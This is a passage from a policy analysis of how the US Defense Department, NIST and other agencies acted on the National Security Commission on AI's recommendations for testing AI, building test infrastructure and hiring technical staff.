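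The CDAO also began to test language models, which generate text. In a red-teaming exercise that it announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in three models when used for two possible tasks in military medicine, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions. They reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. That figure is not a failure rate, because the participants were looking for failures and the count depends on how long they looked. The exercise produced useful test cases and followed the Commission's approach of judging a system by a stated use, but a red team of clinicians would learn little about whether the same models could help someone build a weapon.

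### Test ranges

The department made less progress on ranges, although Congress was willing to spend money on them. C4ISRNET's *Lawmakers recommend $800 million budget increase for defense lab and testing infrastructure* reports that lawmakers proposed adding $422.7 million to the fiscal year 2022 budget for areas such as space, hypersonic weapons, directed energy and the electromagnetic spectrum, and $375.4 million to make ranges resemble the defenses of a more advanced enemy. C4ISRNET did not name AI among the areas. Some of the money may still have helped AI testing, since a range with realistic enemy radars is a better place to test an AI system that has to deal with them.

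A separate National Academies committee studying the department's ranges gave much the same advice as the Commission. At a public workshop in January 2021, a month before the commissioners approved their final report, the committee heard from the officials who run the ranges. Its report, *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority* (2021), cited the Commission on the importance of AI and called for standards, measurement methods and operational scenarios for evaluating AI and autonomous systems.

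Two years later, the department still could not say how far its AI testing resources fell short. The CDAO had started a study with the department's main testing offices to find out whether they had the resources to test AI properly. According to the Air Force study, its main conclusion was that nobody had done an evidence-based analysis of the gaps. Such an analysis would compare the programs that contain AI with the facilities available to test them. Without it, officials asking for money cannot show which test ranges are missing or which programs are waiting for them.

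The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational testing across the services, had a similar difficulty. Its fiscal year 2022 report included AI-enabled and autonomous systems among the areas that need test resources. The services had told DOT&E whether their own resources were adequate, but it did not have enough information to check their answers. In August 2023, at the time of an AI workshop led by DOT&E, a report found that some systems needed range capabilities that none of the national ranges had, according to Inside Defense. DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 report, *Test and Evaluation Resources*, still called for more and better-connected open-air range space where testers could quickly rearrange the scenario.

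The Air Force did build some pieces. In 2022 the CDAO and AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, set up a proving ground for autonomy, data and AI at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Its staff assess commercial technologies and write a test plan for any that look suitable. The 96th Operations Group, also at Eglin, began making a digital copy of the air and ground ranges around the base. The military's Joint Simulation Environment, designed to test fifth-generation aircraft, was expanding to other kinds of test. The National Academies committee called the proving ground "an encouraging first step" and wanted more "sandbox" environments where testers could look for failures in realistic conditions, including failures that appear only when several systems work together.

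### Directives, guidebooks and requirements

The department's best-known rules on testing AI are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive sets requirements for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating both kinds, whether or not they use AI. The National Academies committee cited it as an example of a policy that bridges the gap between weapons built around hardware and those built around software.

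The Commission had little influence on the directive, which already had testing requirements in 2012. The commissioners relied on the department's existing weapons reviews when they argued against a ban on autonomous weapons. The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover a program that ranks intelligence reports, even though such a program can contribute to a fatal mistake. For systems like this, testers had the department's general instruction on test and evaluation, issued in 2020, which does not mention AI. The committee concluded that the instruction could offer them "guiding principles" but no definitive guidance.

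More specific guidance followed. In December 2024, DOT&E issued a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In February 2025, the Department of Defense (2025) published a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, in which it urged programs to bring in testers early. Machine learning developers refine a model continually, so testers who arrive at the end have missed most of the important decisions.

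The department also recommended formal methods, in which engineers prove something about a system mathematically rather than test it. Suppose a drone must never descend below 100 meters over a town. Test flights can cover only some combinations of speed, wind and sensor readings. With a suitable mathematical model of the flight software, engineers may be able to prove that no combination within stated limits will produce a command to go lower. The proof applies only within those limits and depends on the model being accurate. Engineers also need an exact statement of what to prove, and they don't have one for recognizing trucks. Proofs are therefore easier to use for the safety limits around a learned model than for the model's own outputs.

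In September 2025, the Department of Defense (2025) published a companion guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems. One of its topics is the relationship between autonomy and AI, which are easy to confuse. A defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles by fixed rules is autonomous but uses no machine learning, while a program that labels photographs for an analyst uses machine learning but doesn't act on its own. Autonomy raises questions about control and machine learning raises questions about data, so a drone that uses machine learning to find its own targets raises both.

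The Defense Department has changed its definition of developmental testing, which now covers tests of live, virtual and constructive systems, alongside operational testing and throughout a system's time in service. This is very close to what the Commission asked for. In principle, it also removes the sharp break between developmental and operational testing, to which the Air Force study attributed some of the trouble with AI.

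Merging the stages raises the technical question of how much a result from an early, artificial test should count toward a judgment about combat. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, describes research for DOT&E that used Bayesian methods to combine results from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts from an estimate based on earlier evidence and adjusts it as new results come in.

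A simplified example (the numbers are not the center's) shows how the weight given to developmental trials changes the estimate. A detector succeeds in 45 of 50 developmental trials but only 7 of 10 operational ones. Based on the operational trials alone, the estimated success rate is 70 percent, though ten trials are very few. If analysts give every trial the same weight, the estimate is 52 out of 60, or 87 percent. If they count a developmental trial as a fifth of an operational one, the 50 trials count as 10, with 9 successes, and the estimate is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent.

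| Weight of a developmental trial | Calculation | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 / 10 | 70% |
| One fifth | (9 + 7) / (10 + 10) | 80% |
| Full | (45 + 7) / (50 + 10) | 87% |

If the program needs 85 percent, the weight determines whether the detector passes. Combining the data can save months because testers need fewer operational trials to reach a usable estimate. But a program manager who chooses the weight after seeing the results can also choose whether the detector passes. The missing pass marks in the Key Considerations create the same weakness, and the remedy is also the same, to have someone outside the program set the weight beforehand.

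The department went further on requirements than the Commission had asked, but for different reasons. The National Academies committee had recommended following Maven's example and linking new AI proposals to existing JCIDS requirements wherever possible. Its members worried that rigid requirements would delay useful systems, and that testers might even reject a system that performed better than expected because it missed a narrow requirement. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to abolish JCIDS to field weapons faster. Program offices still have to learn how to write testable requirements for AI.

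### What outside reviewers found

The Air Force study is the most detailed outside account of how a service was testing AI after the Commission reported. The Air Force requested the study, and the committee gathered evidence from speakers and particular projects. The committee found that the service's AI work consisted of research, demonstrations, prototypes and upgrades to existing systems. No modern AI had come through the standard process for a major weapons program. Most of the projects the committee reviewed followed sound commercial practice, but each had created its own test procedures, which made the projects hard to assess. The committee concluded that the Air Force could not successfully bring AI into its systems without much better testing.

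The committee attributed much of this to a lack of authority. In 2022 the commander of the 96th Operations Group had also become chief of AI testing for the Air Force's data and AI office. The committee welcomed this, but found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air Force and Space Force had the power to change testing across the department. It recommended appointing a general or senior civilian as "champion" for AI testing, with a budget. The Air Force had set a precedent with experimentation. Its chief of staff chartered a group under General Ellen Pawlikowski to lead that work before an earlier National Academies study of it had finished, and the group was still active years later.

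The committee also recommended permanent red teams for AI, independent but working closely with the testers. It wanted the teams to begin by assuming an enemy would attack at every stage, from data collection onward. It compared them to the pilots who play the enemy in Air Force exercises, and suggested the teams could develop attacks for American use as well as defenses.

Two speakers described problems that could arise from tying AI to an aircraft or other large system. In one case, a delay in flight testing held up an AI capability that could otherwise have been tested quickly. In the other, the office in charge of the host system restricted updates to the AI inside it. The committee proposed doing much of the testing before installing the AI. Early testing can remove many faults cheaply, but the study also describes an autonomy program that test pilots shut off even though it had worked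 in simulation.

The study covers one military department at one time, and its evidence comes largely from people with an interest in better funding for testing. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, was later asked to examine the laws, oversight offices and infrastructure for every kind of testing. The Defense Science Board (2024) urged the department to stop organizing tests around purchasing decisions. It recommended testing and assessing threats continuously, including during training and operations, and preparing earlier to test new technologies. Three and a half years after the Commission's report, the board still considered continuous testing a change the department had yet to make.

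The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concentrated on AI and autonomy. CNAS (2025) divided its findings between system design and testing, and argued that safety depended on all the people who develop, buy and use a system. It wanted the department to provide validated, common simulation tools and to develop strict, testable measures of compliance with the department's principles for responsible AI. It also called for regular conversations between program offices, testers and operators from an early stage, and for test safety policies that covered AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

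The first two of these also appear in the Commission's report. The CDAO had been distributing test software for at least two years by then, so CNAS's call for common tools suggests that the CDAO had not met the need for simulation. *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025) also included modern test infrastructure among its nine recommendations that March.

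In December 2025 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). It compared the department's written test policies with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and using digital twins. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported that GAO found the department-wide policies did not fully match these practices and made 13 recommendations. The review covered weapons in general, and it compared policies rather than testers' daily work, which may be better or worse than the policies require. Still, the 2025 guidebooks had recommended early testing to AI programs while the policies above them lagged behind.

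These reviewers agree closely, but they are not fully independent. The National Academies committee quoted the Commission at length and adopted its recommendations. The specific gaps the reviewers reported are stronger evidence than their agreement: no common Air Force process, no official with enough authority, and no count of the missing facilities.

### A smaller test office and a faster timetable

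While reviewers were asking for more testing, the department cut the staff of DOT&E, the office that oversees it. DOT&E gives Congress and the Secretary of Defense an independent assessment of major weapons before full production. It also advises on budgets for test facilities, as Henninger, a nominee to lead it, explained in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered a reorganization. According to *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025), the order cut the civilian staff by about 75 percent, from 118 to 30, and capped military personnel at 15. Those not kept on were to go on administrative leave within seven days.

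The office kept the duties that the law gives it and dropped others that Hegseth considered nonessential or duplicative. It could therefore still report on major weapons, but with far fewer people to read the test data. Its sponsorship of research into new test methods looks more vulnerable, because a small staff will put its legal deadlines first. A different part of the department produces the guidebooks on developmental testing. But developmental testers work closely with the programs they test, so they cannot replace an office whose value lies in its independence.

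The department's current AI strategy, which Hegseth issued in January 2026, puts speed first. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, where a system does not behave quite as its users intend. He also told the CDAO to get the newest commercial models to military users within 30 days of their public release. Congress has put somewhat more emphasis on testing. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the department to form a team from several offices to assess its AI models and develop a standard framework for doing so. This is the closest Congress has come to requiring the common testing framework that the Commission recommended in 2021.

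The Commission's own statements support Hegseth's argument. In the introduction to their January 2021 draft, the commissioners warned that failing to use AI would leave American service members more vulnerable, and that delay would push the risk onto the next generation. In chapter 7, they accepted that a commander in combat might reasonably use a system for an immediate advantage even if it could fail. Testing takes time that an enemy may not allow, and AI makes this worse because developers update their models so often. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes a department that develops and deploys software faster and faster, but whose testing methods have not kept up.

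The commissioners replied that people will not use systems they do not trust. The test pilots' decision in the Air Force study partly supports this. But pilots can switch a system off, while a clerk whose office has replaced the old software may have no choice. Leaders can also order people to use a system that nobody has tested properly. Distrust will then be harder to see, as when analysts quietly redo the machine's work.

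Testing can also save time if enough systems are faulty. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a test takes four weeks. A serious fault takes five weeks to fix if testers find it, but causes a 20-week delay if it is first discovered in the field, because the unit has to withdraw the system and go back to its old methods. If 30 percent of systems have such a fault, the average delay is 5.5 weeks with testing (4 + 0.3 × 5) and six weeks without it (0.3 × 20). If 10 percent do, the averages are 4.5 weeks with testing and two weeks without it. The average delays are equal at a fault rate of about 27 percent.

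The example counts only time and assumes that the test catches every fault. If a fault could kill someone, testing is worth a long delay even when faults are rare. The argument is also hard to settle from outside because it depends on the fault rate, and an official who skips the tests will not know a new model's fault rate until the model has been in use for some time.

Most of the reviewers tried to avoid the choice by shortening the test. If testers know a system from the start and have the data, software and range ready, they may need one week instead of four, and the break-even fault rate falls to about 7 percent. This was the practical case for the tools and ranges that the Commission requested. The 30-day rule has made them more urgent, because a four-week test of a new model would leave two days for everything else.

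## Measurement standards and independent test centers outside the Pentagon

The commissioners gave NIST, a civilian agency with no regulatory power, the job of working out how to measure AI, rather than leaving it to the Defense Department alone. They also wanted someone other than the builder to check AI systems that affect people in the United States.

### The request to NIST

NIST maintains the country's measurement standards, including the kilogram and the reference samples that laboratories use to check their instruments. According to NSCAI, agencies had no common metrics for judging whether an AI system would perform as intended. In chapter 7, it asked NIST to "provide and regularly refresh" standards, performance metrics and tools that would give agencies confidence in AI models, data, training environments and predicted outcomes. NIST would lead the work and consult experts and users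 from industry, universities and government.

A metric is a quantity, such as the share of targets a system finds. A standard is an agreed document that can specify how to measure that quantity, and a tool might be software that measures it.

For models, the obvious metrics are error rates and how well performance holds up under attack or in new conditions. For data, they include how well the data represent conditions in the field and how accurate the labels are. Label accuracy takes some care to measure, partly because analysts can agree by chance. If two analysts each mark 50 of the same 1,000 aerial images as containing a target, and only 20 of the images they mark are the same, they still agree on 94 percent of all the images. Analysts who each marked 5 percent of the images at random would agree on about 90.5 percent (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects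 for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible, which here gives (94 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A training environment is the software, often including a simulator, in which a model learns. Testers can usefully measure the gap between a model's results inside and outside that environment. If a drone makes 95 percent of its landings in the simulator but 80 percent at a real airfield, the simulator probably leaves something out, such as gusts of wind. "Predicted outcomes" could mean a model's individual predictions or its developers' forecast of how the whole system will behave. Either way, testers have to record the prediction before the test and compare it with the result.

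Even with better metrics, an agency would still have to decide what testing is sufficient, and NIST could not make that judgment for it. In a table of research priorities in the January 2021 draft, NSCAI (2021) listed a common testing framework as a near-term goal and described the main difficulty as "knowing how much and what types of testing is sufficient" for an acceptable level of risk in a given use.

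### Why a civilian agency, and with what money

NIST already had experience testing other organizations' AI. In its face recognition tests, companies submit algorithms, which NIST runs on images the companies have not seen, and NIST publishes the results. NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values*, the eighth chapter of the final report, cites NIST's 2019 results in a note on how error rates differ with age, skin tone and gender. Companies take part voluntarily, and a good score helps them sell. They would have less reason to volunteer if NIST could also punish them for a bad score.

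Nobody has to use what NIST produces, and the commissioners knew that voluntary effort had limits. In NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the Blueprint for chapter 11, they wrote that private development had "vastly outpaced federal policies and regulations" and that the effects of AI products on society had largely been an afterthought. They proposed partnership with industry, including more government purchases of AI. This could work for systems the government buys, because a department can bind the seller to a NIST metric by writing it into the contract, but it can't do this with a company that sells only to the public.

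The request to NIST came with little money. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) sorts the Commission's funding table by agency. For fiscal year 2022, it lists $25 million for an AI testbed and $1 million for third-party testing, both at NIST, and $3.3 million for AI standards across several agencies. These total $29.3 million, less than half a percent of the $8 billion that the Commission proposed for defense AI research and development.

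Measurement research costs much less than building aircraft or data centers, so its small share doesn't prove that the commissioners thought it unimportant. They also made testing methods a priority for non-defense AI research. They wanted to double that research budget every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and NIST would have received part of it. But $1 million would cover little of the cost of equipping and staffing independent test centers. Federal Budget IQ considered the full package, more than $170 billion over several years, "aspirational".

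### Assessments and test centers for systems that affect Americans

Chapter 8 of the final report covers AI in intelligence, homeland security and law enforcement. *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the Commission wanted Congress to require an AI Risk Assessment Report and an AI Impact Assessment on how a system would affect privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. An agency would have to produce both for each new qualifying system that involved "U.S. persons", a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents, and again after each significant refresh. If Congress did not act, the Commission wanted the President to impose the requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), another law firm, named the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among those that would have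 to comply.

The second trigger made sense for learned systems because retraining can change how they behave. But its effect depends heavily on how "significant" is interpreted. If each of ten minor updates raises the false alarm rate by 8 percent, the rate more than doubles (1.08^10 is about 2.16), although no single update looks significant enough to require a new assessment.

The Commission asked each agency to designate an internal office, committee or team to review any AI that affected privacy or civil rights before it was deployed. It also asked the government to establish third-party testing centers, which could provide evidence independent of both the vendor and the agency that wanted the system. Finally, it wanted to strengthen the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that oversees counterterrorism programs.

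Agencies could still use a system after an unfavorable result, but they would have to take steps to reduce the risks and document every risk they accepted. NSCAI noted that using any AI system means tolerating some false positives and false negatives.

Those errors often fall on a minority. Suppose an airport system screens 100,000 travelers a day, 80,000 of them from one group, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of that group and 1 percent of everyone else. It stops 80 innocent people from the larger group and 200 from the rest. The overall error rate is only 0.28 percent, but a fifth of the travelers suffer 71 percent of the mistakes. The Commission recommended that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security check whether people harmed by AI could seek redress, and that the Justice Department issue guidance on AI and due process.

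John Davisson of EPIC, which had sued the Commission for its records, called the mandatory risk assessments one of the most important reforms in the report, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021). He compared them to the privacy impact assessments that agencies already had to write. But he described agencies' compliance with the privacy requirements as "wildly divergent", and the risk assessments might fail in the same way.

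### Audits and shared test beds

In chapter 7, NSCAI also asked for the audits and special reviews described in the Key Considerations. Special reviews depended on how dangerous a system was, regardless of whom it affected, so a targeting program used only abroad could qualify. Oversight bodies had told the Commission that they struggled to see how agencies' systems worked. Vendors wanted to know what recording equipment auditors would expect them to build in.

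The commissioners also proposed a standing group of experts in computer science, law, ethics and attacks on AI. It would sit in the National AI Initiative Office, a White House office that Congress had just created. The group would advise agencies that asked for help but would not test AI systems itself.

The test beds in chapter 11 were for researchers. NSCAI wanted several federal agencies to sponsor a national network of them, with the White House coordinating the spending. Its examples were a test range for self-driving vehicles, a site for disaster relief and a house full of sensors. Some users would receive grants and others would pay fees. A university team could take its rescue robot to the disaster site, run the same course as other teams and publish a score that those teams could try to reproduce. Participation would be voluntary, and a robot that failed the course would go back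 to the laboratory.

Common test sites might have produced some of the benchmarks that NIST needed. But the FBI would not have been required to have a system tested there before using it, so the sites would not have given the public an independent check on that system.

### The origin of the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's best-known work on AI is its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Congress ordered it in section 5301 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. The framework resembles what the Commission asked for, but it could not have come from the final report, which the commissioners approved two months after the act became law. NIST had two years to develop the framework and published the first version in January 2023.

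The Commission could still have influenced the law through its earlier memorandums. The March memorandum, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), and the July memorandum of the same year were both meant to inform decisions on policy, budgets and legislation. In the Blueprint for chapter 11, the commissioners wrote that Congress had adopted part of their earlier recommendation by creating a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and data.

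The commissioners did not claim such credit for the Risk Management Framework in the Blueprint. Its summary of the National AI Initiative Act, the part of the defense act that contains section 5301, mentions NIST only as one of the agencies for which Congress had authorized more AI research funding. The testing framework that the commissioners requested in July 2020 was for the Defense Department. The Act had also been introduced as a separate House bill on March 12, 2020, the same month as the Commission's first memorandum. Congressional and Commission staff may have exchanged ideas, but without a document that connects the Commission to section 5301, it is more likely that Congress and the Commission turned to NIST separately, because measurement was already its job.

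The framework also differs from the chapter 7 request. It divides the work into four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage, and leaves organizations to choose metrics that suit their own risks, so it is closer to the Commission's Key Considerations than to a common set of measurements.

NIST is part of the executive branch, so a new administration can also have the framework rewritten. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The commissioners wanted NIST to update its standards as the technology changed, but they proposed little to protect the standards from changes made for other reasons.

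### What became of the other requests

NIST later built some of the tools, though the immediate instruction came from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required NIST to develop benchmarks, guidelines for red teaming and, with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, testing environments. NIST lists two results of this work from 2024, Dioptra and ARIA. Dioptra is free software for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. ARIA is a program of "sociotechnical" testing, which examines an AI system together with the people and setting around it.

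President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept working on testing. That March it began a project to speed up the writing of AI standards by preparing early texts, or "zero drafts", for standards bodies to develop. NIST chose testing, evaluation, verification and validation as one of the first two topics and later released a detailed outline.

In August 2026, NIST published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for organizations to design their own AI evaluations. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the method is an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests, and the comment period ran until October 6. An agency will learn more from an evaluation designed for its needs than from a generic test. But if the FBI and the Coast Guard each design their own, neither will learn much from a vendor's score on the other's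 evaluation. The Commission had complained about the lack of common metrics.

The proposal for independent test centers made less progress. In written testimony in May 2024, Laperruque (2024), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, was still urging independent testing and high performance standards for AI that the government uses for national security. The Department of Homeland Security had recently promised that its AI would be "rigorously tested", but an agency can do that without giving outsiders access to the system.

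Two months earlier, the White House budget office had told agencies to assess and test AI that could affect people's rights or safety. These rules resembled the Commission's impact assessments but exempted the intelligence agencies and national security systems, the Commission's main concern. According to FedScoop, a federal advisory subcommittee on AI in law enforcement wanted the budget office to go further. The subcommittee asked for a standard approach to field tests and for police agencies to publish their test plans and results even when they decided against a tool. If agencies published only the tests that led to a purchase, a tool that failed in nine cities and did well in a tenth would appear to have a perfect record.

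In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, announced a joint effort with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They are developing more consistent ways to test AI before agencies use it, starting with models on GSA's platform for federal workers. The center does not sell the models, so this comes closer to third-party testing. But the partners describe their goal as helping agencies adopt AI faster and more securely, and they did not set up an outside check on agencies that don't want one.

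### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which meets parts of several of the Commission's requests. Some participants supply a task and the data for it, which nobody else can get, and others submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data, scores them all the same way and publishes a leaderboard. In the program's road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a "neutral 3rd party".

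The data are hidden because a model's training data may include questions from a public test. Suppose model A can answer 70 percent of new questions correctly and model B can answer 75 percent. If A's training data included 30 percent of a public test and A gets all of those questions right, it will score 79 percent on that test (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70) and appear better than B. On hidden data, the expected scores are 70 percent for A and 75 percent for B.

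NIST also plans to publish the uncertainty of each score, which matters when a test is small. With 200 hidden questions for each model, the margin of error on the five-point gap between A and B would be about nine points, so A could easily be ahead by chance. With 2,000 questions, the margin would be less than three points.

AITE is still small, having begun with three tests and results from a single model. All three involve image analysis by models that handle both pictures and text, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists their subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to expand in four phases to hundreds of tasks and to make the system secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data. The pace depends on its capacity and on how many people take part.

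The program comes closest to the Commission's request for common metrics and tools that NIST would keep up to date. It also provides third-party testing, but of a limited kind. Companies choose whether to enter a model, and a poor result affects only its place on the leaderboard. Agencies don't have to send NIST a system that affects Americans before deploying it. The tests also score models on set tasks, whereas chapter 8 was concerned with whole systems used by border agents and investigators.

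NIST's approach to data is the opposite of what the commission recommended in chapter 11. The commissioners wanted the national test beds to collect data and share them with researchers for training as well as evaluation, because good data were scarce outside the large companies. AITE has to keep its data from developers, because its scores are credible only as long as developers cannot train on those data. A government that wants to do both has to collect two datasets, one to share and one to keep secret, and replace the secret one whenever it leaks.

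## Hiring and keeping people who can test AI

Designing a test range, red-teaming a model and replacing a leaked dataset all require people who understand machine learning. NSCAI's *Chapter 6*, the final report's chapter on technical talent, says the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies faced an "alarming talent deficit" and calls this the greatest obstacle to making the country AI-ready by 2025. In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work also call it the greatest obstacle.

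### Why agencies needed their own experts

The Commission argued that an agency with no experts of its own would eventually understand AI too poorly to make good purchasing decisions. It disagreed with some officials who had told it that the government should manage projects and data and leave all AI development to contractors. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) added that contractors have to fulfill their contracts and have little incentive to challenge a badly written requirement. A contractor paid to find 90 percent of trucks in desert images will deliver that, and someone at the agency has to notice that the contract doesn't cover forests.

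The argument is even stronger for testing. An agency can hire a second company to test the first company's product, but then it needs someone who can judge the second company's report.

The commissioners' most debatable claim was that the biggest obstacle to recruiting experts "is not compensation". They accepted that the government could not match private salaries, but mainly blamed the perception, "and too often the reality", that technologists in government struggle to do meaningful work with modern tools. The wording is the same in the January draft and the final text.

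The evidence for it was thin. The footnote cites only discussions that the Commission's staff held in May 2019 with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the Pentagon. People on that team had already accepted government pay, so they could describe what frustrated them at work but could not reliably say why others had turned the job down. The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps* reports that Clyburn later said the commissioners had talked with hundreds of government officials. Those officials knew how short-staffed they were, but they had also taken government jobs.

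The draft also covered hiring authorities, the legal permissions that let an agency recruit in a particular way, such as without the usual competition. The commissioners wrote that hiring was too slow but that they had been "unable to identify a gap in hiring authorities for the digital workforce". The published summary of the final chapter repeats the complaint about slow hiring but omits this finding, although there was evidence for it. *Senate Hearing 116-268* records that the average federal hire took 98 days in 2018, against a target of 80, and that agencies seldom used most of the hiring authorities they had. Adding more would not have helped much if personnel offices ignored the existing ones.

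### How the proposals would have worked

The commissioners wanted departments and some agencies to set up Digital Corps modeled on the Army's Medical Corps, which manages doctors' careers separately from those of infantry officers, with its own training, certificates and rules for promotion. A Digital Corps would do the same for technologists, assigning them to posts and removing them from any that wasted their skills. This proposal could have supplied more testers than any other, because a corps could have certified people in AI testing and moved them to whichever program needed them. That would have depended on each agency creating testing posts.

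In July 2020, NSCAI proposed a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps for people who would not leave their jobs. Members would work for the government at least 38 days a year, the same as the military reserve's traditional one weekend a month and two weeks a year. MeriTalk reported that the Commission proposed members commit to five years, and Air & Space Forces Magazine described incentives of up to $50,000.

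About seven such reservists would supply the working days of one full-time employee. They could have joined a two-week red-teaming exercise, but they could not have monitored a system all year. The draft had called them civilian government employees, but the final text made them "special government employees", a legal category for temporary staff with looser conflict-of-interest rules. This change would have made it easier to recruit people from AI companies, and more important to keep them away from products made by their employers or their employers' competitors.

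The most ambitious proposal was a US Digital Service Academy, an accredited university modeled on the five military academies. Students would intern at agencies and technology companies, go through security clearance while studying, and owe the government five years of civilian service, according to Federal News Network. They would start at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale. Philip Altbach of Boston College thought the proposed $40 million was too little for a new university and would have given it to community colleges, Times Higher Education reported in *Call for new US tech university to feed graduates into government*. Griffiths said the commissioners had once considered a network instead, according to Federal News Network.

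The academy could not have produced graduates by 2025, the Commission's deadline for the country to be AI-ready. If it had admitted its first students in the fall of 2022, they would have graduated in 2026 and then needed several more years to become experienced testers.

The commissioners also asked for new career fields, so that a specialist could be promoted without becoming a general manager. The civilian fields they proposed were software development, software engineering, knowledge management, data science and AI. Testing was not included, so a tester would have had to fit into one of those. They also wanted government technologists to have software, data and computing infrastructure as good as industry's. In the draft they wrote that agencies "regularly denied" skilled staff access to software engineering tools. A tester without a current machine-learning library may be unable to run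 the model.

NSCAI's *Chapter 7* requested full-time responsible-AI officials to run training, advise on policy, coordinate with other agencies and influence purchasing. Outside the Defense Department, this work was done mostly by part-time volunteers. Like the White House's standing group of experts, these officials would not have run tests, but a senior official who understood test results could have stopped a purchase that a junior tester could only question.

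### What Congress and the agencies adopted

Congress acted first on the Commission's smaller requests. It included several of the Commission's early proposals on talent in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's notice *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final Report and Recommendations* (2021). The next year's act, signed in December 2021, created a Digital Talent Recruiting Officer in the Defense Department, though the Commission had asked for recruiting offices in each agency and military service. The Future of Defense Task Force's *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) lists the provision for the officer as section 909.

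In August 2021 GSA launched a US Digital Corps, which shared a name with the Commission's proposal but had a different design. It was a two-year fellowship for technologists at the start of their careers, like the one the Federation of American Scientists' *The Digital Corps* had separately proposed in the hope of recruiting thousands a year. GSA's program brought these technologists into agencies but did not provide the career management afterward that was the purpose of the Medical Corps model.

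Training was easier to agree on because it used people the government already employed. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) recommended $5 million in fiscal year 2022 for the Army's AI and data science training and $10 million for the Air Force's Digital University. In October 2022, President Biden signed a law requiring AI training for federal employees who buy and manage technology. A trained buyer is more likely to ask a vendor how many of the test images showed forest, but a short course will not teach the buyer to run the test.

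The government partly adopted the proposed career fields. Its personnel office created an occupational category for data scientists in December 2021. But when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advertised for an AI research scientist four years later, the official title was "IT Specialist (AI)", in the same category as the people who run agencies' computer networks. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gives the details.

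Congress did not create the academy. Members of the House introduced bills for a digital reserve in 2021 and 2023, but neither became law.

Responsible-AI officials were slow to appear outside the Defense Department. According to Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023), the committee was still asking the White House in April 2023 to make sure every agency had a senior official in charge of AI with enough power and resources. It also wanted the vacant post of director of the national AI initiative filled. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to name chief AI officers, and the Trump administration kept these posts. The officers must promote AI as well as manage its risks, so they have less independence than the Commission's version of the job might have offered.

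The largest effort to hire specialists began in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring agencies to recruit AI experts quickly under their existing hiring authorities. By July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires. This fits the draft's finding that the law already allowed faster hiring. But those hires covered many kinds of AI work, so only some can have been testers.

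### Departures and new recruits since 2025

Much of this progress was soon reversed. In 2025 the administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) drove the firing of many government technologists, and GSA closed 18F, a team that had built software for other agencies. That December the administration announced a US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms. At a House hearing in 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how officials could reconcile this recruiting with the earlier firings, which had left technologists "very nervous about working in government". PYMNTS reported that other members raised the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees and a proposed $325 million cut to NIST.

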